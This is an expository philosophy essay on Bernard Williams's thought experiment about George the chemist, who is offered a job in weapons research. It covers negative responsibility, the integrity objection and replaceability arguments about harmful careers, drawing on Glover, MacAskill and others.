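# George the Chemist: Bernard Williams's Case and the Ethics of Joining a Harmful Enterprise

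## The case, and why utilitarianism tells George to accept

George the chemist is a thought experiment by the English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003). George needs work and objects to chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague offers him a job researching it, and if George turns the job down, a keener man will take it. He faces the familiar choice of whether to join an enterprise he thinks harmful when staying out will not stop it. Williams used the case to criticise utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right act is the one that leads to the most happiness, and to argue that utilitarians cannot make sense of integrity.

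The case comes from *Utilitarianism* (1973), a short book of two essays. In the first, J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism. In the second, *A critique of utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams attacks it, though he did not intend the essay as a point-by-point reply. The attack was part of his longer opposition to systematic moral theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life was too untidy for any such theory to capture.

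Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only according to the value of the states of affairs they lead to. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures this value by happiness or the satisfaction of people's desires. Some texts, such as Pomona College's lecture notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), treat the two words as equivalent. The difference matters for George's case because Williams traces much of what he dislikes in utilitarianism to its consequentialist structure, which would remain if value were measured by something other than happiness. Smart defends act-utilitarianism, which applies the test to each act separately. The agent compares the effects of every available act on everyone's welfare and does the one with the best total.

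### The offer

George has just taken a PhD in chemistry and finds it extremely difficult to get a job. His health is not very robust, which limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work to support the family. They have small children and serious trouble finding childcare, and the strain is harmful, especially to the children.

An older chemist who knows about this says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that he is not too keen on it himself, but that the job and the laboratory will still be there if George refuses. He also knows that the job would then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously. He is making the offer partly because he is alarmed about this other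 man. George's wife, to whom he is deeply attached, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. Williams asks what George should do.

George's job is in research, a detail that retellings tend to omit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he makes weapons of mass destruction. An anonymous study diagram, Coggle's *character and integrity*, puts him in a factory for nuclear warfare and describes his replacement as "equally or better qualified", whereas Williams described him as keener. A University of Notre Dame teaching abridgement, *Against Utilitarianism*, keeps the laboratory but cuts the older chemist's alarm and the wife's opinion. These changes affect the argument, because a half-hearted worker on a production line may produce about as much as an eager one, while the pace of research can depend a good deal on who is doing it. The rival's zeal therefore matters more in a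 laboratory than in a factory.

### What each feature contributes

A utilitarian compares the outcome if George takes the job with the outcome if he refuses it. The first less the second is the counterfactual difference, and one can break it down like this:

D = F + (R − G) − C

F is what George's family gains from the salary, less whatever the rival loses by missing the job. R is the harm that the rival's research would do, and G is the harm that George's would do. C is the cost to George of doing work he thinks wrong. If D is above zero, accepting is better than refusing. Williams offers no formula and no figures, but his story makes F large and R probably larger than G. (The older chemist calls the replacement certain and the greater zeal only likely, so R − G is a matter of expectation.)

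Suppose first that nobody else wants the job. R disappears, because the post stays empty if George refuses, and the sum becomes F − G − C. The relief to George's family now has to outweigh a real addition to weapons research, and a utilitarian could easily conclude that he should refuse. Much of the case for accepting therefore depends on the replacement argument, that taking a harmful job does little or no harm because someone else would otherwise do it. There is a separate dispute about whether a replacement is ever as certain as the older chemist says.

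If the rival is available but no keener than George, R and G cancel out. The research goes ahead at the same speed either way, so the choice depends on whether the family's income outweighs George's distress. This is roughly the situation in the Coggle version. Accepting is probably still better, but only because of the income. The older chemist can present the job as a way of reducing harm only because the rival is zealous. Oddly, this means that the good George would do in the laboratory consists in working less hard than the rival would.

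If George had a private income instead, F would be zero or negative, since the rival may need the salary more. The calculation would then weigh a likely difference in pace between two chemists at the start of their careers against George's distress. That might still favour accepting, but not by an obvious margin. The family's need makes the verdict secure, and it also means that George cannot treat refusal as a sacrifice that he alone makes. His wife's opinion further strengthens the case for accepting, because in Williams's account she does not share his objection. If she did, her distress would count against the job too, and the two of them could choose hardship together.

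If George had no objection to chemical and biological warfare, C would be zero and the rest of the sum would stay much the same, but there would be no dilemma. He would be a chemist who needs work and has been offered a job. His opposition is the whole reason the case is hard, yet in the utilitarian comparison it appears only as C, one man's discomfort. Williams's complaint about integrity starts from this mismatch.

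### From valuing outcomes to negative responsibility

Why should the rival's research count in George's decision at all? It would be the rival's work, after all. Williams argues that a consequentialist has to count it, because of what consequentialists take to be valuable. On his account their central idea is that only states of affairs have value in themselves. An act has value because of the state of affairs it produces or, in some cases, helps to make up, as when a person simply enjoys doing it. The argument then runs:

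1. If only states of affairs have ultimate value, the way to judge an act is to compare what the world will contain if the agent does it with what the world will contain if the agent does not.
2. That comparison covers everything that follows from the choice, by whatever route. Some results follow directly. Others follow because a second person, given the opening, decides to do something. Once the description of the outcome is complete, including any pleasure or pain that people take in their part in it, it makes no further difference who produced it.
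3. So if an agent knows that refusing will lead to a worse outcome than accepting, and refuses voluntarily, the agent is responsible for the worse outcome.

Williams calls this negative responsibility, the idea that a person is as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they bring about themselves. He uses "responsible" only for what a person has to take into account when deciding what to do, which leaves open whether anyone should blame that person afterwards.

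If George accepts, the laboratory has a reluctant researcher instead of a zealous one, and his children have a better life instead of continuing to suffer. He knows that refusing would lead to the worse outcome, and he can prevent it. A utilitarian will therefore say that he should accept and, if there are no further special factors, that this is obviously the right answer. Williams is troubled by both the answer and the claim that it is obvious. He expects many readers to wonder whether accepting could be right at all.

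The argument depends mostly on step 2. Williams connects this step with a principle of impartiality that many non-consequentialists also accept. Under this principle, the mere fact that a benefit would go to me is no moral reason to prefer that it does. Consequentialists extend the principle from receiving benefits and harms to producing them, so the mere fact that I would be the one doing the harm makes no difference either. Williams grants that this can look like the more serious attitude, but he thinks its high-mindedness is part of what is wrong with it.

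A critic can reject step 2 without holding that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Williams illustrates this weaker position with promises. Suppose that several people will keep their promises only if one man breaks his. Someone can believe that a world with more kept promises is better and still believe that this man ought to keep his own, because it is not his business to get everyone else to keep theirs. Someone who reasons this way about George can agree that the world is worse with the rival in the laboratory but deny that George has to take the job to keep him out.

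Williams pairs George's case with a second one. Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty Indians, chosen at random, as a warning to people who protest against the government. The captain offers to let Jim kill one of the Indians as a guest's privilege. If Jim does, the others will go free, but if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the prisoners and villagers are begging him to accept.

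Jim's case has the same structure as George's, but far more is at stake. In both, if the agent refuses to do something he finds detestable, another man will act and the result will be worse. Negative responsibility implies that Jim should shoot. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim and wrong about George. This difference depends on his account of integrity.

### Two side effects that might change the answer

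A utilitarian who is uneasy about sending George to the laboratory could look for consequences that the older chemist left out. Taking the job might, for instance, disqualify George from more beneficial work later. Williams is generally suspicious of such additions because they are usually quite uncertain, and people accept them on weaker evidence when they favour the respectable answer. His example is the claim that telling one particular lie will make people in general less disposed to tell the truth. He thinks two kinds of effect are worth examining.

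George may feel so bad about the work that his later conduct and his relations with other people suffer, which might cancel out the advantages of accepting. Williams argues that if George feels bad because he thinks he has done wrong, he is mistaken by utilitarian standards, since accepting was the better choice before his feelings were counted. A rational utilitarian would not have such feelings. George may have them anyway, but they count at most as one man's feelings, and a utilitarian should not encourage them by giving them a lot of weight.

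Williams then argues that a utilitarian should give George's feelings of guilt no weight at all. He imagines a society in which a racial minority does no harm, but the majority are so prejudiced that merely knowing it is there makes them very uncomfortable. If that discomfort counts, and the minority is small enough, the utilitarian calculation could favour removing it. A utilitarian can avoid this result by refusing to count pain that people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. But George's guilt is that kind of pain, so it should not count either.

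This part of the reply is weaker for George than for Jim. Jim's feelings matter very little next to nineteen lives, however one counts them, but Williams concedes that George's feelings are a larger share of what is at stake. The discounting rule also removes only George's own pain from the sum. If misery at work made him a worse father, his children's suffering would not rest on any mistaken moral view, so a utilitarian would have to count it in full. If the effect at home were bad enough, F could become negative.

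The other side effect is precedent. People tend to think they may do what someone else has actually done, so George's acceptance might encourage others to take similar jobs when they should not. Williams thinks such people would be confused, since copying George is the best thing to do for anyone in the same position, and anyone whose position differs in a way that matters has misread his example. A utilitarian still has to count the influence of that confusion, but must be realistic about its size. George has no public role, and other people have probably already made up their minds on this subject, so his example would probably have little influence. That seems fair for an unknown chemist with one job offer, but it would be less convincing for a well-known scientist whose choice other people were watching.

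In the later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams deals with the remaining doubts by stipulation. He considers only what he calls a reliable choice, in which it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to the worse outcome or to something worse still, and the balance favours the detestable act even after every side effect is counted. He points out that no utilitarian could say such cases are impossible. He is equally critical of opponents of utilitarianism who avoid the problem by doubting the facts, for example by insisting that hijackers never keep their promises. As a general strategy, he calls this "a cop-out". He thinks both sides notice that some neglected factor is possible and then treat it as fairly probable.

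### What the example leaves out

Williams admits that his examples are schematic and may beg as many questions as they illuminate. They arbitrarily restrict the agent's options, an objection he thinks people might raise particularly against George's case. They also start with the situation already under way and cut off questions about how the agent got there, which he thinks applies more to Jim's. He leaves both stories as they are and says that a reader who finds these defects crippling should rework the examples in a richer form. He adds that anyone who rejects all imagined cases will have trouble discussing real ones too, because thinking about a real choice involves asking how one would see it if things were somewhat different.

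The defects matter less given Williams's purpose. He wants to know whether readers accept the utilitarian's way of looking at the question before he asks whether they agree with the utilitarian's answer. He did not offer the examples simply as tests for utilitarianism to fail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading them as counterexamples.

The missing alternatives matter a good deal to the verdict itself, though. On a utilitarian view the right act is the best one available, so showing that accepting is better than refusing settles what George should do only if he has no third option. The older chemist has influence in one laboratory and might have some in another, or he might find a way to keep the zealous rival out without putting George in. Either possibility could make accepting the wrong choice by utilitarian standards, but George would still be responsible,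 by those standards, for whatever the rival did that George could have prevented.

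## The integrity objection and the replies to it

Williams's main complaint would stand even if George had more options, because it concerns how a utilitarian has to regard his own convictions when he chooses. Williams uses "project" for anything a person aims at or cares about, from food and shelter to a political cause, and one of his examples of a cause is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A commitment is a project that a person identifies with so deeply that it is part of what their life is about. People can be committed to another person, an institution, a career or the pursuit of danger. A person has integrity, in Williams's sense, when their actions flow from their own convictions and commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with an old meaning of the word, wholeness, rather than the more familiar meanings of honesty and uprightness.

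### The argument

The integrity objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, but people do not become happy by pursuing happiness alone. They have to want, believe in or at least be content with other things. Without such projects the utilitarian's aim would have nothing to work on.
2. Some of these projects are commitments, and people who have them may well be happier than people who do not.
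3. A utilitarian who is deciding what to do must treat his own commitments as one set of satisfactions among all those he can affect. They get no extra weight for being his.
4. Other people's projects therefore settle what he does. He should help their harmless projects along and frustrate their harmful ones, whenever that produces the best total.
5. When the total goes against one of his commitments, he has to step aside from it. What he does no longer comes from his own convictions, so he is alienated from his own action. Williams calls this an attack on his integrity "in the most literal sense".

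Step 4 is easy to see in George's case, since he would spend his working life on weapons research largely because another man is too enthusiastic about it.

A utilitarian could try to block the argument at step 2 by counting only what people want for themselves and leaving out their moral convictions. Williams thinks this gives a crude picture of human desire, with selfish wants at one end, impersonal benevolence at the other and nothing in between. He does accept that step 5 is harmless for most projects. If someone has to miss a concert to drive a neighbour to hospital, we can reasonably tell them that their evening counted but was outweighed.

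Nicholas Marshall's master's thesis, *The Meaning of Integrity* (2025), uses a menu to illustrate how commitments differ from tastes. A diner who likes both schnitzel and carbonara can swap one for the other and lose very little, but a vegetarian by conviction who finds pork in both dishes cannot treat that conviction as one more taste to trade off.

George is distressed because he thinks the research is wrong. If a drug could spare him all the distress, C, which stands for that distress in the utilitarian comparison, would fall to zero, but his reason for refusing would be the same. Williams's objection is therefore not that giving up a commitment hurts, which a utilitarian could answer by making C larger. Williams thinks that a man who is prepared to see his commitment as a source of good and bad feelings has already conceded the argument to the utilitarian.

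### Why George and Jim come out differently

Williams says that, seen in this light, the utilitarian's mistake about George is not hard to spot. He only supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, and adds that nobody could find this out by asking only the utilitarian's questions. He argues for neither verdict at length. He says anyone discussing Jim's case has to start from the difference between Jim killing someone and Pedro killing people because of what Jim does, and then explain why this difference seems to matter less for Jim than for George, or to matter in a different way.

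He suggests asking how far a strong objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed. If Jim hates killing because he hates people dying by violence, then shooting one prisoner revolts him but serves the concern behind the revulsion. But the same question applies to George. If he opposes the research because of what the weapons would do to people, slowing it from the inside might serve his commitment better than staying out, and William MacAskill has claimed that integrity can favour taking the job. Refusal is easier to defend if George also objects to taking part himself, but Williams tells us only that he opposes chemical and biological warfare.

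Williams also asks how much it matters that the people at risk are real and present rather than hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere. The prisoners are in front of Jim, begging. Nobody can identify the people the rival's research might harm, and there may never be any. Williams thinks the prisoners' presence may simply affect Jim, and that carefully weighing reasons might not even be decent. This certainly separates the two cases, but it is less clear that it justifies different answers, because a death from gas would be no less serious if it happened ten years later in another country.

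In a 2023 study of the objection, the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh draws attention to whose project each action would serve. If Jim shoots, he acts under pressure and carries out the soldiers' aim of frightening protesters, so he is less responsible for the killing than he would otherwise be. If George joins the laboratory, he takes on weapons research as a project of his own. That seems right for a chemist who means to do the job well, but less so for one who takes it to slow the work down.

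### What the objection claims

Philosophers still disagree about what the objection is supposed to prove. R. M. Hare took the two cases as counterexamples, but Williams later rejected that reading.

Others take the complaint to be that utilitarians demand too much. Samuel Scheffler, whose *The Rejection of Consequentialism* Marshall discusses at length, pointed out that nearly every moral theory tells people to give up their projects when things get bad enough. If that alone violated integrity, only complete egoism would escape the objection. He traced the problem to the rule that a person's concerns may count for no more than they would from an impersonal standpoint, and proposed permitting people to give their own projects extra weight. George could then presumably refuse the job as long as taking it would make a small enough difference.

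Marshall argues that this misses the point. His best evidence is another of Williams's examples, in which a man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Scheffler's permission lets him save her. But Williams thinks the man has had "one thought too many" if he reflects that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife. So a theory can allow what the man wants to do and still be wrong about how he should think about it.

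Marshall himself reads integrity as the ordinary fact that a person has lasting motives of their own. Most people have several commitments, and they cannot deliberate as if all but the utilitarian one belonged to somebody else. George may accept the job, but he cannot find the choice obvious. Marshall compares him with Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon's duty to her is as strong after he decides as it was before.

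Venkatesh also thinks the objection is about how people think, but he draws a stronger conclusion, that people who accept utilitarianism cannot have commitments. They have to regard all their projects impartially and as dispensable, and nobody can regard a commitment in either way. He calls a project dispensable to someone who is willing to consider acting against it as a real option. Committed people can imagine acting against a commitment, and in an extreme case they may even do it, but they have to think in a way that is new and unsettling to them, while a utilitarian just does another calculation.

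Marshall's reading explains why Williams was so troubled that utilitarians find the cases obvious. It does less to explain why he called the utilitarian answer for George wrong, since an agonising choice can still have the answer that utilitarians give. Venkatesh's version is more damaging to utilitarianism, but utilitarians can reply, as he does, by agreeing that their view rules out commitments of this kind and arguing that people ought not to have them.

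### Is George being self-indulgent?

If George refuses, his wife and children continue to suffer as a result, and the rival does the research anyway. He can seem to be protecting his own moral purity by letting other people suffer.

Williams discusses a version of this charge, which he calls squeamishness, in 1973, mainly in connection with Jim. George takes his feelings about the job as signs that the work is wrong, not simply as unpleasant experiences. One can fairly ask whether he is right about that and whether he is entirely serious, but calling him squeamish does not help to answer either question. It only invites him to look at his feelings as a utilitarian would, and adds nothing if he already does.

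In the later essay on moral self-indulgence, Williams locates the fault in a person's motive. A self-indulgent person cares less about other people than about being someone who cares about them. Williams compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image as a great Tristan. Utilitarians can have this fault too. A man who puts the general welfare first and abandons someone who depends on him may be attached mainly to the idea of himself as a benefactor.

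Williams denies that concern for one's own integrity must be self-regarding in this way. He argues that integrity is not a motive, and so has no characteristic thought. People who act with integrity think about whatever they care about, so George would be thinking about chemical weapons. Even the thought "not through me" expresses no particular motive. It can come from fear of contamination or from pride, but also from a refusal to let other people's threats or example push one into something one has other reasons to reject.

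This is a good answer to an accusation about George's motives, provided that he really is thinking about the weapons. Williams admits that people find it hard to tell which motive they or others are acting on. He treats it as some evidence against self-indulgence when the agent himself suffers for his choice. George does suffer for his, but so do his children, who have no say in it.

A critic could also grant that George's motives are perfectly good and still point out that his children need the money. Williams has no direct reply. His own account seems to make the problem worse, because George is presumably committed to his children as well as opposed to the weapons. If so, each choice goes against a commitment central to his life, and it is hard to see how integrity alone could require him to refuse.

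### Commitments that do good overall

Many utilitarians would say that Williams has confused a test of right action with advice on how to think. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level, people do best to follow fairly simple principles and the feelings that go with them. They need utilitarian reasoning at the critical level, to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. On this view, a utilitarian can be glad that George recoils from weapons research, because the world is probably better with chemists who do.

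Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, develops the related idea that someone who wants to be as happy as possible may do better by thinking less about happiness. He compares this person to a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. The player teaches himself to love the game for its own sake, and he starts to win. He would have given up the experiment if it had failed, but his love of the game is real. *The Alienation Objection*, an online introduction to utilitarianism, describes the moral counterpart, Railton's sophisticated consequentialist. This person is committed to leading the life that is in fact best by consequentialist standards, but is not especially concerned with thinking like a consequentialist.

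Railton argues that a commitment can be genuine even if it depends on a condition of this kind. Someone can be committed to both a spouse and a child, each for their own sake, though at most one of these commitments can take priority when they conflict, and nobody would call the other one fake. He also thinks that a sensible person does not keep reconsidering their commitments, so a commitment can be conditional without being easy to discard. This counts against Venkatesh's premise that nobody can regard a commitment as dispensable.

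Venkatesh shows how a utilitarian could give George's commitment more weight. George's opposition to chemical weapons would influence how he votes, what he says and which protests he joins, perhaps for decades. The job could erode that opposition, because he would hear more arguments in favour of the research, would probably have to give up campaigning and would depend on the work for his salary. Williams's argument for ignoring irrational guilt does not apply to these losses, because they are not feelings of guilt. A utilitarian should therefore want George to take the job only if it does more good than everything his commitment would otherwise lead him to do. This makes the job harder to justify, though perhaps not by much, since one obscure chemist's votes and protests may achieve very little.

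Williams doubts that anyone can have the dispositions utilitarians admire and still reliably do what utilitarianism requires. One way of thinking can interfere with another, and George cannot wholeheartedly oppose the research while making sure that his opposition gives way whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against it. Utilitarians sometimes compare moral feelings like his to a lapsed Catholic's guilt at missing Mass. But the lapsed Catholic wants to be rid of his guilt, whereas George endorses his feelings, and the utilitarian wants him to keep having them on most occasions.

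Suppose George refuses, and a utilitarian calls him a good man who did the wrong thing. This would usually suggest that he would have chosen differently if he had thought more clearly. But George thought exactly as a man of his kind does, and the utilitarian is glad that he is that kind of man. Williams concludes that utilitarians have to want some people, on certain predictable occasions, to give the wrong answer when they ask themselves what is right.

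That is uncomfortable but not contradictory, and Railton accepts something close to it. He allows that a person might be happiest if they stopped believing that only happiness matters, and he thinks happiness could still be the correct test of how to live. Cocking and Oakley (1995) object to Railton that a consequentialist's friendships suffer from the standing disposition that governs them, even if the consequentialist never acts from a consequentialist motive. George's opposition to chemical weapons would suffer in the same way if he held it only on condition that it did the most good. That condition might never make a practical difference in many people's lives, but it does in George's, so a utilitarian of this kind must either say that he should take the laboratory job or treat his refusal as a good man's mistake.

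### Bad commitments and the general good

If the rival is zealous because he believes in chemical weapons, his work would express his deepest convictions, and he would have as much integrity, in Williams's sense, as George has. This raises the question of what value integrity has in such a man.

Williams calls integrity an admirable human property but not a virtue, and he never claims that acting from a conviction makes the conviction right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is also not offering integrity as one more good for utilitarians to weigh. So he can admit that the rival has integrity and still condemn what the rival does. But this also means that George cannot justify refusing by pointing to his own integrity, and must point to what is wrong with the research. Williams himself says that his remarks about integrity do not solve practical dilemmas on their own.

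Railton has a related worry about unexamined commitments. People often form their deepest projects when they are young, in a particular family, class or culture, and they lose some autonomy if they never question those projects. This is fair, but examining a conviction is different from outweighing it. George can ask himself whether he is right about chemical weapons and change his mind if he is not. The utilitarian wants him to take the job even if he examines his view and still holds it.

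A different reply is that a person can be committed to the general good itself. Such a person keeps their integrity when they do what utilitarianism requires, because they are acting on their own deepest conviction. Williams answers that this project cannot be the only one people have, since it consists in helping other projects along. The reply does seem to work for a chemist whose one overriding commitment is to the general good, but George is not such a chemist. He could perhaps become more like one, and *The Alienation Objection* describes a version of utilitarianism in which concern for the general good includes direct concern for particular people. George might then take the job for the sake of those the weapons could injure, but he would still have to set aside his objection to the work.

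Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, argues that the kind of integrity worth having commits people to extremely demanding obligations in the world as it now is, on any plausible view of morality, including Williams's. As Venkatesh summarises her case, any plausible theory requires people to put their commitments aside in an emergency, and emergencies are common when there is so much extreme poverty alongside so much wealth. If she is right, utilitarianism is not the only theory that requires people to act against their commitments.

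*Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* replies that a duty to rescue a particular person in immediate danger does not extend so easily into a general duty to help humanity. Venkatesh is sympathetic to Ashford but thinks she answers only part of the objection, because Williams was also concerned with how utilitarians regard their commitments when no emergency requires them to give anything up. Ashford's argument makes it harder for George to rely on his opposition to the weapons alone, since his children's trouble is close at hand and he could relieve it. It is less clear whether her argument also obliges him to keep the rival out, because the rival's research does not yet endanger anyone.

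## The argument that someone else would do the job anyway

The case for keeping the rival out rests on the older chemist's prediction that the rival will take the job if George refuses. People excuse many kinds of harmful work with the same prediction. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (cited here in its 2003 Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover, a philosopher, points out that if this is a good excuse, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not excuse, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Most people would not take the excuse seriously from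 a torturer, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences has trouble saying what is wrong with it.

### "My share is too small to matter"

Glover separates the scientist's excuse that someone else would do the job anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Sometimes a contribution only seems too small because the problem is so large. A donation that saves one life looks like nothing beside a famine, but that life is no less important because the donation cannot reach everyone.

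In other cases the individual's effect is tiny. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit goes home thinking he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

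George might tell himself that one junior chemist hardly affects what a large laboratory produces. The principle of divisibility answers that excuse, but not the older chemist's argument that someone else would take the job. If George would contribute a hundredth of the harm and his rival would contribute just as much in his place, the total is the same whether or not George accepts. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises Glover's view as being that an act that makes no difference at all is not wrong.

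A common response is to ask what would happen if every scientist took such jobs. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, replies that the question must describe the act fully: what would happen if every scientist took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it? The answer is then the same as for one scientist. Leaving out the replacement changes the answer, but only because it ignores a fact that affects the outcome.

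Glover thinks the side effects of taking the job offer more promising reasons to refuse it. The scientist could look for useful research instead. If he joins, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons work, while a refusal on principle does a little to discredit it. A disappointed applicant would only complain about the shortage of jobs. If the scientist takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without losing it, he has to deceive people constantly, and Glover doubts that anyone can confine dishonesty to one part of their life. He may also come to despise himself, and people need some self-respect to act morally at all.

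Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals. Refusals could work this way if each one made the next scientist a little less willing to apply.

Glover then describes a scientist for whom the side effects may not be enough reason to refuse the work. This man has little influence, a large family to support, not much money and hardly any chance of another job. His position is very close to George's. Glover thinks side effects are normally good reasons against weapons research, even when someone else would certainly take the job, but he does not think they are always decisive.

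### Calculating the difference

The comparison R − G, the rival's harm less George's, assumed that the rival was certain to take the job. Let p be the chance that he takes it if George refuses, and E the harm that follows if the post stays empty. Measured in harm alone, the counterfactual difference is:

H = G − [pR + (1 − p)E]

Accepting the job prevents harm if H is negative and adds harm if H is positive. In an invented example, George would cause 6 units of harm, the rival would cause 10, and leaving the post empty would cause none.

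| Situation | Harm if George accepts | Expected harm if he refuses | Difference (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is certain to replace him (p = 1) | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| The chance of replacement is 60% (p = 0.6) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The chance of replacement is 50% (p = 0.5) | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| p = 1, but the displaced rival does 5 units in another laboratory | 11 | 10 | +1 |

If the older chemist is right about the rival, George's restraint makes accepting the job 4 units less harmful than refusing it. If the chance of replacement is only 60%, accepting and refusing do the same expected harm. Below 60%, accepting does more, however little George enjoys the work.

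In the last row, the rival is still certain to take the job if George refuses, but the totals also include what the rival does if George accepts. A man who is zealous about chemical weapons will probably look for similar work. If he finds it, George has only moved him to another laboratory, and there are now two weapons researchers instead of one. But that laboratory might otherwise have hired someone else. Suppose this third chemist would have done 4 units of harm there, and does none after losing the post to the rival. Refusing then leads to 14 units of harm and accepting to 11, so accepting prevents 3. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, calls this chain of replacements the Iteration Effect, though nobody could trace it very far in practice.

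In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn points out that many firms offering ordinary jobs have no fixed number of posts and hire every good applicant they can find. Someone who turns down such a firm leaves it one worker short, so p, the probability of replacement, is close to zero. One commenter replied that the hiring standard probably rises as more people enter the field, which would offset part of each newcomer's effect.

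Kuhn also uses a simple supply-and-demand model, in which one extra applicant adds about e_d / (e_s + e_d) of a filled job. Here e_d and e_s measure how strongly employers' hiring and the supply of workers respond to wages. If the two are equal, each extra applicant adds half a job. In a comment on the essay, Todd says the figure is usually between 0.2 and 0.8, which corresponds to a p between 0.8 and 0.2. George's break-even point of 0.6 lies inside that range, so in the invented example he could not tell from the range alone whether accepting would do good or harm. But he has better evidence than a typical applicant, because the older chemist has a particular man in mind.

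### MacAskill on controversial careers

The fullest defence of taking such jobs is William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He asks which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, and leaves aside what anyone is obliged to do. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient who would save nine, so by taking it she saves only one extra life a week. If she instead took a well-paid job and gave most of the money away, almost all of her donations would be money that charities would not otherwise have received, because the person who would have had that job in her place would probably have donated very little.

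MacAskill argues that it is often better to fund charity through a lucrative but morally controversial career than through a harmless one that pays less. He considers the objections that the work harms people and that it violates the worker's integrity, and describes conditions under which each fails.

MacAskill argues that the objection from harm fails if nobody ends up worse off. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. The company's emissions harm everyone slightly, but her replacement would have caused at least as many. People threatened by climate change therefore lose nothing if she takes the job, and some may gain from her donations. He thinks they would all ask her to take it if they understood the situation. He compares her with Jim, who kills a man who would have died anyway.

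Weapons research fits this condition badly. Two chemists with different ideas may develop different weapons, and armies may use those weapons on different people. George could then make somebody worse off even if he did less harm overall.

MacAskill's second condition for cases like this is that a career can still be preferable if the harm is a foreseen but unintended side effect and the good is large enough. He imagines a philanthropic trader whose speculation makes wheat prices less stable and so hurts poor people. She hurts different people than her replacement would have, but does not aim to hurt anyone. If she does less harm than the replacement, that alone gives her a reason to take the job, even if a harmless career would pay her just as well. If she does as much harm or more, her donations have to do far more good than her trading does harm. George does not want anyone to be gassed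 either, but chemical weapons are made to injure people, so their designer cannot easily call the injuries a side effect.

On integrity, MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but argues that most people choosing a career are in a different position. Many have no deep commitment against oil or finance, and students may not have formed deep commitments at all. Others misunderstand the commitments they have. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for a petrochemical company because people who do so usually damage the climate. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating her salary, MacAskill thinks her aversion is mistaken and integrity requires her to revise it. He cites Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this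 than he would have by refusing.

MacAskill may not be able to say this and still make an exception for George. George's aversion to the laboratory looks like the campaigner's mistake unless he also objects to taking part himself. Engels is also an awkward model for George, because Engels spent his wages on his cause, while George would spend his on childcare.

MacAskill's other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. He also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. MacAskill says that anyone who objects to harmful careers because of the harm must explain why Schindler acted well. That is a fair demand, but Schindler can be defended on the ground that he rescued particular people from almost certain death, and this defence does not depend on a guess about his replacement's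 enthusiasm.

MacAskill accepts that people who take such jobs may burn out, or may pick up their colleagues' values and stop donating. He suggests that they join a community of like-minded people, declare their intentions publicly or sign a legally binding deed to give. These remedies suit a donor better than they suit George, because a public declaration would reveal to his employers that he intends to work slowly.

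### Second thoughts at 80,000 Hours

MacAskill was president of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that Todd helped to start. In its early days, the organisation sometimes used the replacement argument as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Todd apologised for this in 2015 in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, writing that it had at times given "a misleadingly simple view" of the matter.

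Todd still thinks that a person's real effect in a job is usually smaller than it looks, but he objects when people treat it as negligible. If someone's apparent effect is a great deal of harm and the real effect is half of that, the harm is still large. He adds that employers often cannot find a substitute at the same salary, and that their first choice may be much better than the next candidate.

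Being the better candidate for a harmful job is a reason to turn it down. Williams says that the rival is keener than George, but not which of them is the better chemist. If George is much more talented, he might do more for the weapons programme half-heartedly than the rival would do with all his zeal. G would then be larger than R, and George would add harm by accepting, even if the rival were certain to take the job otherwise.

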